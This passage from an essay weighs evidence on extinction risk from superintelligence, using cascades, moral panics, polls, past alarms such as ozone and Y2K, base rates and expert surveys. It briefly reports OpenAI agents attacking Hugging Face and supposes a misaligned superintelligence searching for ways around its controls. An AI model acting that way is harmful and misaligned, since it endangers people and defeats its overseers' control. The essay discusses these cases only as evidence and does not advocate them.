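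(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²)

If each clue is right 60 per cent of the time, both members of a pair choose correctly with probability 0.48 and wrongly with probability 0.28. The line therefore goes wrong with probability 0.28/0.76, or about 37 per cent. One person acting alone would be wrong 40 per cent of the time, so a line of a million people is only slightly more reliable than one person. If 101 people instead voted in secret, each following their own clue, the majority would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. When each clue is right 90 per cent of the time, the line goes wrong only 6 per cent of the time.

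A cascade is also fragile. Everyone in the line can work out that it depends on very few clues, so one well-publicised piece of new evidence may reverse it. An abrupt change in people's beliefs after a little public information arrives is therefore a sign of a cascade, since beliefs that depend on many separate judgements should change slowly.

In the model, Ann cannot tell Carol what her clue was, but people in real disputes can share their evidence. Joseph Carlsmith can publish his six premises, for example, and readers who study them are examining his evidence and not just his conclusion. The model does fit people who see only that hundreds of famous scientists signed a statement. It fits sceptics equally well. A computer scientist was also following a cascade if she dismissed the subject in 2015 because all her colleagues did.

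### Fear that is easy to remember

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein extended the idea in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example. They repeat a story because it is vivid, and each repetition makes the danger seem more common. Some people also profess a belief they don't hold, to avoid looking callous or foolish, and others then mistake their statements for evidence. Campaigners can start this process on purpose.

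One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls where residents learned in 1978 that they lived beside buried chemical waste. Months of alarming coverage helped bring about the evacuation of hundreds of families and a national law on toxic sites. Kuran and Sunstein argue that researchers never firmly established how much harm the waste had done.

Jacob Coxon's resignation had everything such a cascade needs: a young man, a fortune and a simple, frightening sentence. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the week after Dario Amodei's appeal, in which 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. But the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society had risen only from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent, which could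 be chance in a poll of 1,277 people. The attention had apparently changed few minds about AI in general, though fear of extinction, which the poll did not track, may have risen more.

Social pressure has also worked against the worry. Researchers who feared that AI might end humanity had good reason to keep quiet while most of their profession considered the idea silly. When hundreds of people signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, some had probably changed their minds and others had only become willing to say what they already thought. The number of signatures doesn't show how many people were in each group.

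### Five marks of a moral panic

The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda set out five marks of a moral panic in their 1994 book *Moral Panics*. The table applies them to the alarm about superintelligence.

| Mark | What it means | Superintelligence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Many people are measurably more worried | Present |
| Hostility | The public turns on a group of people it holds responsible | Partly present: most Americans distrust AI companies' leaders, but the main object of fear is a machine |
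| Consensus | A large part of society agrees that the threat is real and serious | Partly present, with a growing division between liberals and conservatives |
| Disproportion | The worry is much greater than the danger | Unknown |
| Volatility | The worry appears suddenly and may vanish as quickly | Present in the news, but much weaker in opinion polls |

The label depends on the fourth mark, disproportion, because a society that is concerned, angry and united about a real danger is behaving sensibly. To show that a worry is out of proportion, a critic has to know how big the danger is, which is the question the label was supposed to settle.

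Critics can sometimes tell that a worry is exaggerated. In the 1980s, some American campaigners claimed that satanic cults murdered 50,000 people a year, when the police recorded about 20,000 murders a year in total. Goode and Ben-Yehuda recommend looking for exaggerated or invented figures like these. They also suggest comparing the attention a danger gets with the attention given to equally harmful ones, and checking whether the worry grew while the danger stayed the same.

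None of this works well for superintelligence. There is no official count to check a 10 per cent chance of extinction against, and AI systems have become much more capable as the worry has grown. The comparison with other dangers is the clearest test, and it doesn't suggest panic, because Americans are still far more likely to name nuclear war than AI as a cause of extinction. Anyone who calls the worry a moral panic is therefore assuming that the danger is small, and needs a separate argument for that.

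### Whether the first worriers copied each other

The cascade model gives us a reason to ask how many of the early worriers judged for themselves. Probably a handful did. When Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would take control, he referred to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel, in which people destroy their machines for fear that the machines will evolve into their masters. I. J. Good had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, and the two had discussed thinking machines, so Good's 1965 paper was not wholly independent.

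Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the problem through his work on automatic control, including the aiming of anti-aircraft guns. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he pointed to a program that had learned to beat its maker, Arthur Samuel, at draughts, and warned that people must be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Samuel published a rebuttal in the same journal that year. Wiener therefore had some evidence for his worry, and he faced informed criticism from the start.

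Later worriers are more closely linked, so it would be a mistake to count them all as separate witnesses. The novelist Vernor Vinge cited Good in a 1993 essay that made the idea popular among futurists. Eliezer Yudkowsky picked it up from Vinge, and he and Bostrom were both on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. Musk recommended Bostrom's book in August 2014 and wrote in the same post that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates recommended the book the next year.

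Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio's changes of mind are better evidence. Both had known of the argument for years without being much alarmed, and became worried in 2023 after seeing what the new language models could do. Hinton also gave a technical reason, that copies of a machine can share what they learn, which MIRI points out too. But the two men are old friends who spoke out within weeks of each other, so their views together should count for more than one independent judgement but less than two.

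Finding out how many experts judged the risk independently is more useful than counting signatures. In an invented example, a reader starts at a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and gives one expert's worry a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If a thousand experts have all copied the first, the combined ratio is still 1.5, and her estimate rises to about 7 per cent. If five experts have judged independently, the combined ratio is 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6, and her estimate rises to about 29 per cent.

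### Whether opinion moves with events

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults in early April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. ChatGPT was four months old, and technology leaders had just called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. YouGov has repeated the question several times since, and Nanji reports the late 2024 result in *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

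| Date of survey | Very or somewhat concerned | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | YouGov |
| November 2023 | 43% | YouGov |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | Nanji |
| March 2025 | 37% | YouGov |
| June 2025 | 43% | YouGov |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | YouGov |

Most of these surveys reached about 1,100 people, so a difference of less than about five points between two of them may be due to chance. The fall to 36 per cent and the recovery to 45 per cent are both larger than that.

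Critics complained in 2023 that the first survey had frightened people by mentioning "profound risks" before it asked about extinction. YouGov therefore ran a second survey a few days later with the questions in a different order, and the result was again 46 per cent. But in the second survey only 43 per cent were concerned about the end of the human race in general, while 66 per cent were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned about extinction from nuclear weapons should also be concerned about extinction in general. Mentioning a specific cause evidently makes people more likely to say they are worried, so the changes over time are more informative than any single figure.

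Between 2023 and late 2024, public concern fell by ten points, even though AI systems improved rapidly and nobody solved the problem of controlling them. To that extent, the alarm of 2023 resembled a fad. But more than a third of Americans were still worried at the lowest point, and concern had recovered by April 2026, months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Neither that attack nor Coxon's resignation can explain the recovery.

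A general change of mood may explain more. Gallup (2026) found that 40 per cent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026. Opinion about extinction changed in nearly the same way, which suggests that many people answer the extinction question according to how they feel about AI in general. That feeling has worsened over the longer run. *Pew survey* (Knight, 2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2026.

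The total stayed stable, but concern also shifted considerably within age groups. In April 2023, 60 per cent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. Three years later the figures were 43 and 44 per cent respectively. Concern had apparently fallen among younger people and risen among older people, although small samples and differences between the surveys make the exact changes uncertain. A fashion fading among the young would not explain the rise among older people.

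Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to reduce the worry either. In the second survey of 2023, 63 per cent of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. In late 2024, 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, well above the average. These people may have learned something alarming from the systems, or just heard more from others who worry.

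### The new political divide

For three years, fear of extinction from AI was not partisan in the United States, but that has begun to change. Clearer Thinking's study of October 2025 detected no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

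Other polls from that autumn differ on how deep the divide is. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans said AI posed a high risk of human extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap, with 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concluded from a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults that opinions about AI did not closely follow party. In the Public First poll of the same week, equal shares of left and right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The gap probably depends on the question asked, and it may still be forming.

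Political cues are a likely cause of the change since 2023. President Trump has championed the AI industry since he returned to office, and in September he called the danger a hoax. Egalitarians' distrust of big business, which Douglas and Wildavsky would point to, can't explain the change by itself, because liberals presumably distrusted big business in 2023 too, when they were no more worried than conservatives.

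An experiment by Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, supports this explanation. The firm told people they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Respondents supported six proposed rules for AI whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the disagreement was mostly about whom to believe.

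Liberals and conservatives have had access to the same AI systems since 2023. If one group's concern has risen by 19 points and the other's has hardly moved, at least one of them is responding to something besides those systems. We can't tell which from the polls. Liberals may have overreacted to a warning that fits their dislike of powerful companies, or conservatives may have ignored good evidence because their leaders told them to. Americans split in a similar way over climate change. The two parties differed little about it in the late 1980s, then moved far apart over the next two decades while the scientific evidence that people were warming the planet grew stronger.

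## Compare it with past alarms

There have been many past alarms, including climate change, and people who argue about superintelligence can usually find one that supports their view. Sceptics often mention Y2K, the computer fault that many people expected to cause chaos on 1 January 2000. People who are worried prefer asteroids and the coronavirus, where those who dismissed the danger were wrong. A comparison picked this way adds very little, because whoever picked it already knew the outcome.

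It is better to choose the questions first and ask the same ones about every case. Did anyone understand how the harm would happen? Could people measure early signs of it? Did anyone without a stake in the warning confirm it? What happened where nobody took precautions?

### Whether a bomb could burn the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make hydrogen in the air and water fuse into helium, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023). The energy released might fuse more atoms until the whole atmosphere burned. Physicists later worried more about nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, as saying that igniting the atmosphere would be "the ultimate catastrophe",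 and that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than running the risk.

A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from its reactions faster than it loses energy as radiation. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin therefore calculated a safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained

The reaction dies out if the factor is above 1. The three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided, and the factor still stayed above 1. It fell to about 1.6 only at a temperature that would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres to produce, and at that size another kind of energy loss would widen the margin.

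Hackaday, like many accounts, dates their report to six months before the first atomic test in July 1945. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog dates it to August 1946, a year after the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but the blog's author has not seen it and isn't sure that the physicists used the same reasoning before the test. The 1946 report also ends less confidently than its reputation suggests. It calls for more work because the experimental basis was unsatisfactory. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore laboratory in California ruled out the idea for the air and the sea. They found that the oceans would burn only if they held twenty times more deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, than they do, and a bomb of 20 million megatons went off.

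This was a good way to handle a frightening idea, because people who understood the physics looked for the worst that could happen and found a margin of safety. But good physicists also make mistakes. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to explode with the force of about six million tons of TNT. The actual force was fifteen million tons, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the bomb's ingredients.

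Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg drew a general lesson in their 2010 paper *Probing the Improbable*. Anyone who relies on an argument for safety should include the chance that the argument is flawed:

total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a calculation puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the risk in those cases is one in a hundred, the overall risk is about one in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

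### The population bomb

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, opened his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* by announcing that the battle to feed humanity was over. Hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, he wrote, "in spite of any crash programs." The world had about 3.5 billion people, and at its current growth rate the population would double in 35 years. India had just been through two failed monsoons and depended on American grain.

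The worry had rich backers. Hugh Moore, who made his fortune from Dixie paper cups, had published a pamphlet with the same title in 1954. John D. Rockefeller 3rd had founded the Population Council, and the Ford Foundation paid for family planning in India. The forecast turned out to be wrong, so anyone who dismissed it as a rich man's worry reached the right conclusion, but partly by luck.

World population has since passed eight billion, and famine has killed a much smaller share of it than in the decades before Ehrlich wrote. Terrible famines struck Bangladesh in 1974 and Ethiopia in the 1980s, but hundreds of millions of people did not starve. New varieties of wheat helped India double its wheat harvest between 1965 and 1972. The Rockefeller Foundation had paid for much of the research behind them, and some of the money that promoted the worry about population also came from the foundation.

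Ehrlich had said that acting would not be enough to prevent the famines, so his forecast can't be defended by saying that population control prevented them. That defence would work only for a forecast of what would happen if nobody acted. Birth rates also fell in countries that made little official effort to lower them. Brazil had no national programme of population control, yet the average number of births per woman fell from about six in 1960 to a little over two in 2000.

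The remedies did great harm in India. In a single year, 1976–77, while Indira Gandhi ruled under emergency powers, the government sterilised about eight million people. Officials had quotas to fill, and some withheld wages or licences from men who refused. An official inquiry later counted more than 1,700 deaths linked to the operations. Ehrlich's book had supported compulsory sterilisation for Indian men with three or more children, and had called it coercion in a good cause. He did not cause the campaign, because India had run its own family planning programme since 1952.

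### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere intact. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, and each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

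Laboratory work supported the chemistry, but nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, said there was too little evidence to justify strict rules. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 anyway. *EEA draws key lessons from history on using precaution in policy-making* (European Environment Agency, 2002) includes the ozone layer among cases in which governments had to make policy amid scientific uncertainty or surprises.

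In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by about a third. American satellite records showed the same hole. In 1987 scientists flew instruments into it and found that ozone was scarce where reactive chlorine was plentiful. Governments agreed that year to cut production of CFCs, and in 1988 DuPont said it would stop making them.

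Molina and Rowland correctly identified CFCs as a threat to ozone, but they expected a slow thinning around the world, not a hole over Antarctica. The sudden loss there came from reactions on the surface of icy clouds, which nobody had put in the models. A forecast that gets the details wrong can therefore underestimate the danger.

Because CFCs spread worldwide, scientists had no unaffected country to use as a comparison, but they could compare different periods. Ozone losses grew while chlorine was building up and stopped growing after governments cut CFC production. NASA researchers later simulated a world that had kept making CFCs, and two-thirds of its ozone was gone by 2065. This is only a model, but its chemistry also reproduces measurements of the real atmosphere.

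### Y2K

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. In the late 1990s, consultants and officials warned that the resulting failures would spread from one system to another. The fault was real, and technicians could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward. The United States spent about $100 billion on repairs, and Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste* puts the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $500 billion.

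Little went wrong because of Y2K. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists late Medicare payments, double charges on credit cards and a fault in a spy satellite system, but no serious disruption. The committee concluded that the Y2K spending had been necessary. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated the work under the United Nations, called the work uniquely successful.

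In *The Y2K scare* (2004), the Australian economist Quiggin argues that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. He points out that Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999 and that Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. Some Western governments had planned to evacuate their diplomats from Eastern Europe, but the date changed there without serious trouble. An Australian government report added only that a Slovenian magazine had printed the wrong date on an issue.

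Quiggin also uses a forecast by Gartner, a consultancy that had promoted the concern. Gartner expected 35 per cent of the failures to occur during 1999 and the rest, about twice as many, in 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, he says the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. This goes too far, because a small risk may produce no failures in one year and a few in the next. The comparison between countries is much stronger evidence.

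The Senate committee admitted that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising". It suggested that countries that started late had learned from others and made many repairs in the last two months of 1999. It also noted that 32 countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found some. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said that people overseas were too embarrassed to talk about their problems. That could explain why small failures such as billing errors went unreported, but countries could hardly have hidden a national blackout.

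The predictions of collapse were therefore wrong, but we still don't know how much of the repair work was worth its cost. The committee's own figures suggest that experts had overestimated at least one danger. In early 1999 they expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into machinery to fail, but by the end of the year testing had lowered that estimate to 0.001 per cent. Quiggin wrote in *Y2K*, 25 years after the event, that hardly anyone had changed their mind and that almost no peer-reviewed research had examined whether the effort was needed. He was a public sceptic before 2000, so he has a reputation to protect, as do the officials who ran the repairs.

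### How superintelligence scores

| Alarm | Understood mechanism | Measurable early signs | Independent confirmation | Where nobody acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning atmosphere | Yes, well enough to calculate a margin of safety | None | None; later work ruled it out | The test went ahead and the air did not burn |
| Population bomb | Partly; the forecast underestimated better crops and falling birth rates | Rapid population growth and poor harvests | None for famine on the predicted scale | Birth rates fell in Brazil without a national programme |
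| Ozone depletion | Yes, though the theory missed the Antarctic hole | Yes, falling ozone levels | Yes, from the ground, satellites and aircraft | Losses grew until governments cut production |
| Y2K | Yes for single faults, no for a general collapse | Minor faults before the date | Yes for the faults, no for the collapse | Little went wrong in Italy or Eastern Europe |
| Superintelligence | Partly; nobody can calculate the size of the effect | Some, but people dispute what they mean | None for a catastrophe | Nobody can observe this yet |

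Among past alarms, the population bomb is the closest to superintelligence in mechanism. Ehrlich knew that people need food and that their numbers were growing. Joseph Carlsmith knows that power helps with almost any goal and that AI systems are becoming more capable. These facts don't show how large the effect will be. Ehrlich was wrong because he underestimated how farmers and parents would adapt, and people who worry about AI may be underestimating engineers in the same way. But a misaligned superintelligence, unlike a famine, might search for ways around new methods of controlling it.

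The physicist Max Tegmark has tried to make the risk from superintelligence something that can be calculated, like the risk of igniting the atmosphere. In 2025 he urged AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence before they built one, and called this figure the Compton constant. His own estimate was about 90 per cent, based on a model of how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. That model is much less secure than nuclear physics, and other researchers could reasonably choose different assumptions and get a very different answer.

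The early signs of danger from superintelligence resemble those of ozone depletion between 1974 and 1985, when laboratory evidence supported the worry but nobody had measured the predicted harm. The AI evidence has since moved beyond the laboratory, because OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face. But ozone can be measured in agreed units, so a reading from Antarctica meant the same thing to DuPont's chemists as to environmentalists. People can look at the same AI incident and disagree about whether it shows a dangerous tendency or ordinary carelessness. A columnist for the technology news site ITWeb blames such incidents on excessive permissions, exposed passwords and poor supervision.

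The columnist also compares superintelligence with Y2K, arguing that dramatic predictions made a repairable fault seem beyond human control. The comparison is useful for failures like a badly protected password, but less so for misalignment. Y2K programmers knew what kind of mistake to look for and could correct it line by line, which nobody can yet do with an AI system's goals.

Like ozone depletion before 1985, the danger from superintelligence has not been independently confirmed. CFC manufacturers disputed that their products were dangerous, whereas the leaders of several AI companies have warned about their own. Independent confirmation will still be harder to get, because outsiders need the companies' cooperation to study unreleased systems, while Farman's team could measure ozone without the manufacturers' help.

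There is also no country to serve as a comparison, as Italy did for Y2K, because a system that escaped human control in one country would endanger even the countries that had been cautious. The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere is the closest case in this respect, since a single test would have affected everyone. But physicists tested the bomb after they believed they had ruled out disaster, and nobody has a comparable result for superintelligence.

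### Two hundred failed dates

Four famous cases are too few to give a base rate, so some writers use longer lists. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, and every prediction whose date has passed was wrong.

If an event has never happened in 200 attempts, a simple average gives it a probability of zero, which is too confident. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that avoids this. It assumes that, before anyone looks at the record, every possible rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is then:

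(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With no successes in 200 attempts, this is 1/202, or about 0.5 per cent. The rule gives the first person to predict the end of the world an even chance of being right, which is generous. It also treats each attempt as independent evidence, but someone who names a new date each time the last one passes, as the American preacher Harold Camping did, may account for several attempts. If, hypothetically, the 200 dates came from only 20 independent sources, the estimate would rise to 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent.

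Thelot puts AI on such a list because the worry follows an old pattern, and Maciej Cegłowski compares it to a religion for much the same reason. In the old pattern, a flawed world receives a prophecy and comes close to destruction, until a saviour brings about a paradise. In the AI version, the saviour is the researcher who solves the problem of control. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter more as an expression of ancient fears than they do for policy.

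The pattern fits some of what people say about AI, though it fits Eliezer Yudkowsky's view badly, since he expects no rescue. It also fits real dangers. Thelot illustrates two of the stages with an approaching asteroid that scientists deflect at the last moment, and asteroids do hit the Earth. The ozone story has a polluted sky, a warning from scientists and a treaty that averted the danger. Religious predictions usually relied on scripture or revelation, whereas people can check some of the premises about AI, and this is a better reason to separate AI from most of the list.

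### Alarms that other people called false

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), written for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner looked at 88 warnings about health and the environment that other writers had dismissed as false alarms. Only four met their definition of a false alarm, but they did not find that the other 84 warnings were true.

A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the warning and scientists had later become at least 67 per cent confident that the suspected danger did not exist. About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, including the long-term effects of mobile phones, the evidence was not yet clear. Most of the rest did not meet the definition for other reasons. For example, large studies had found no link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, but the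 claim that the vaccine causes autism did not count because no government had restricted the vaccine.

If about 29 cases were real and four were false, roughly 88 per cent of the clear cases were real. If all the remaining cases turned out to be false, the share would drop to 33 per cent. Hansen and Tickner took most of their cases from a few books that complained about false alarms and excessive regulation, so the sample probably contains an unusually large number of false alarms, though their strict definition reduces the number counted. They admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

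One of the four false alarms Hansen and Tickner discuss shows that a mistaken warning can still be reasonable. In 1976 a new swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and new strains had always led to major epidemics before. The American government vaccinated 40 million people, but the epidemic never came and some people died because of the programme. Hansen and Tickner say that even with hindsight it isn't obvious that the decision was wrong.

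The sociologist Allan Mazur used a more balanced list, described in Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. Another researcher had collected 31 controversial health warnings from 1948 to 1971, before the truth of many of them was known. Mazur judged 18 valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution, and when they did not arrive amid news of other threats. Heavily publicised warnings were no more or less likely to be true. This supports treating how fashionable a concern is as almost no evidence for or against it, although 31 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect.

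Warnings about superintelligence don't fit Mazur's two signs of a true warning especially well. Some come from distinguished scientists, but much of the case began in essays and on blogs, and the September alarm came amid worries about jobs and data centres. His pattern has exceptions, though. Rachel Carson was writing as a journalist when she warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*, which appeared soon after two other chemical scares.

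### Choosing the list

| List | What its compiler counted | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| Thelot | More than 200 dates for the end of the world | None; about 0.5% by Laplace's rule |
| Hansen and Tickner | 88 alleged false alarms | At least 33%, and 88% of the cases that clearly fall into one group or the other |
| Resources | 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971 | 58% |

A reader can therefore get almost any starting estimate by choosing which past cases to list. This is called the reference class problem, and no formula solves it, because superintelligence belongs to many classes at once, including predictions of the end of the world, warnings from scientists and new technologies. It is sensible to write down a rule for what belongs on the list before checking how the cases ended, and to try several such rules. If the estimate changes a lot, as it does here, the base rate deserves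 little weight.

"Came true" also means different things on these lists. A valid warning on Mazur's list identified a real danger to health, but none of the 18 dangers killed more than a small fraction of humanity. His 58 per cent is at best a guide to whether a warning identifies a real danger, and reading it as the chance of extinction would be a bad mistake.

A successful response can also make a true warning look false. If governments had banned CFCs in 1974, Farman might have found nothing unusual above Antarctica, and people might now consider Molina and Rowland's warning a false alarm. But people can excuse any failed prediction this way, so they need evidence that the danger was growing before anyone acted, or that it caused harm where nobody acted. Such evidence exists for ozone depletion but not for the predicted Y2K collapse.

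### What survivors cannot count

A record of past alarms is misleading about extinction in a way that it isn't about other disasters. On Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski says of the physicists who calculated that the first atomic bomb test would not ignite the atmosphere, "Since we're all attending this conference today, we know they were right." The audience did know that the atmosphere had not burned, but their presence is poor evidence of how safe the test was, because nobody could have attended a conference if it had.

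If 1,000 planets each faced 200 dangers, and each danger had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, about 134 planets would survive them all, because 0.99<sup>200</sup> is roughly 0.134. Historians on those planets would look back on 200 warnings that came to nothing. Historians on perfectly safe planets would find the same record. Among people who are alive to read it, the record therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and they cannot use it to tell which kind of planet they live on.

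Some philosophers object that survival itself is evidence, since a person is more likely to be alive on a safe planet than on a dangerous one. The argument is unsettled, but in 2005 Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a way around part of it, according to a reader's comment on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. If natural disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. The Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded that such disasters strike a planet less than once in a billion years. Their method works for dangers that have existed throughout that history, such as exploding stars, but not for a technology that nobody has built yet.

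This problem affects only disasters that leave nobody to record them. People could still observe an AI system that did a trillion dollars of damage, or one that took power and left most of them alive, so the fact that neither has happened so far is ordinary evidence. It is weak evidence about superintelligence, because no superintelligence has existed. The problem also doesn't affect the calculation about nitrogen, which depends on measurements and physical laws rather than on the physicists' survival.

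The choice of list still matters after new evidence arrives. None of Mazur's 18 valid warnings led to extinction, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 20 chance that the next valid warning will. Multiplying this by 58 per cent gives about 3 per cent, six times the figure from the failed dates. Most of that difference comes from the length of the lists, because the rule cannot produce a very small number from only 18 cases. If two readers start from these estimates and both update correctly on the same evidence, with a hypothetical likelihood ratio of 10, one goes from 0.5 to about 5 per cent and the other from 3 to about 24 per cent.

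## Read the expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

The starting estimate depends too heavily on the choice of list to be much help, and expert estimates also vary widely. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) took its headline from Evan Hubinger's estimate. The median answer in large studies of experts and forecasters ranges from under half a per cent to 10 per cent, and some smaller groups give far higher figures. Before using any such number, a reader should check whom the pollsters asked, who answered, how the question was worded, and how well the same people have forecast before.

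How a survey words its questions can matter more than who answers them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, about what the United States spent on Y2K repairs, so those answers aren't comparable with estimates of human extinction.

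It also matters who declines to give an estimate, because an average leaves them out. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a permanent loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors put it at 60 to 80 per cent, others called it low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it.

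### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. It writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 people answered. Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

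| Probability that respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But the groups were assigned at random, so the gap suggests that naming a specific cause made the outcome seem more likely. YouGov's polls of the public suggest the same.

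Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those from North America and Europe. Those who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those who had thought little about them. More thought may have improved their judgement, but people who are already worried also think about the subject more. Academics and industry researchers both gave 5 per cent.

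AI Impacts published the next survey's results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The survey got more attention because the results came out during the alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation. The researchers had answered in December 2024, so the alarm cannot have inflated their answers, but the answers also don't reflect anything AI systems have done since. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median for the general question had doubled to 10 per cent.

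Respondents' views changed less than the doubling of the median suggests. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. In 2023, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, depending on the version. A year later, the share was 51 per cent for the three versions combined. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a small rise that takes this share past half can move the median straight from 5 to 10 per cent.

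Researchers' answers also vary widely around the middle one. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them said 1 per cent or less and a quarter said 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything" and that an outsider therefore has no consensus to trust. He is right that there is no consensus on the number, but the survey does refute the claim that hardly anyone who works on AI takes the danger seriously.

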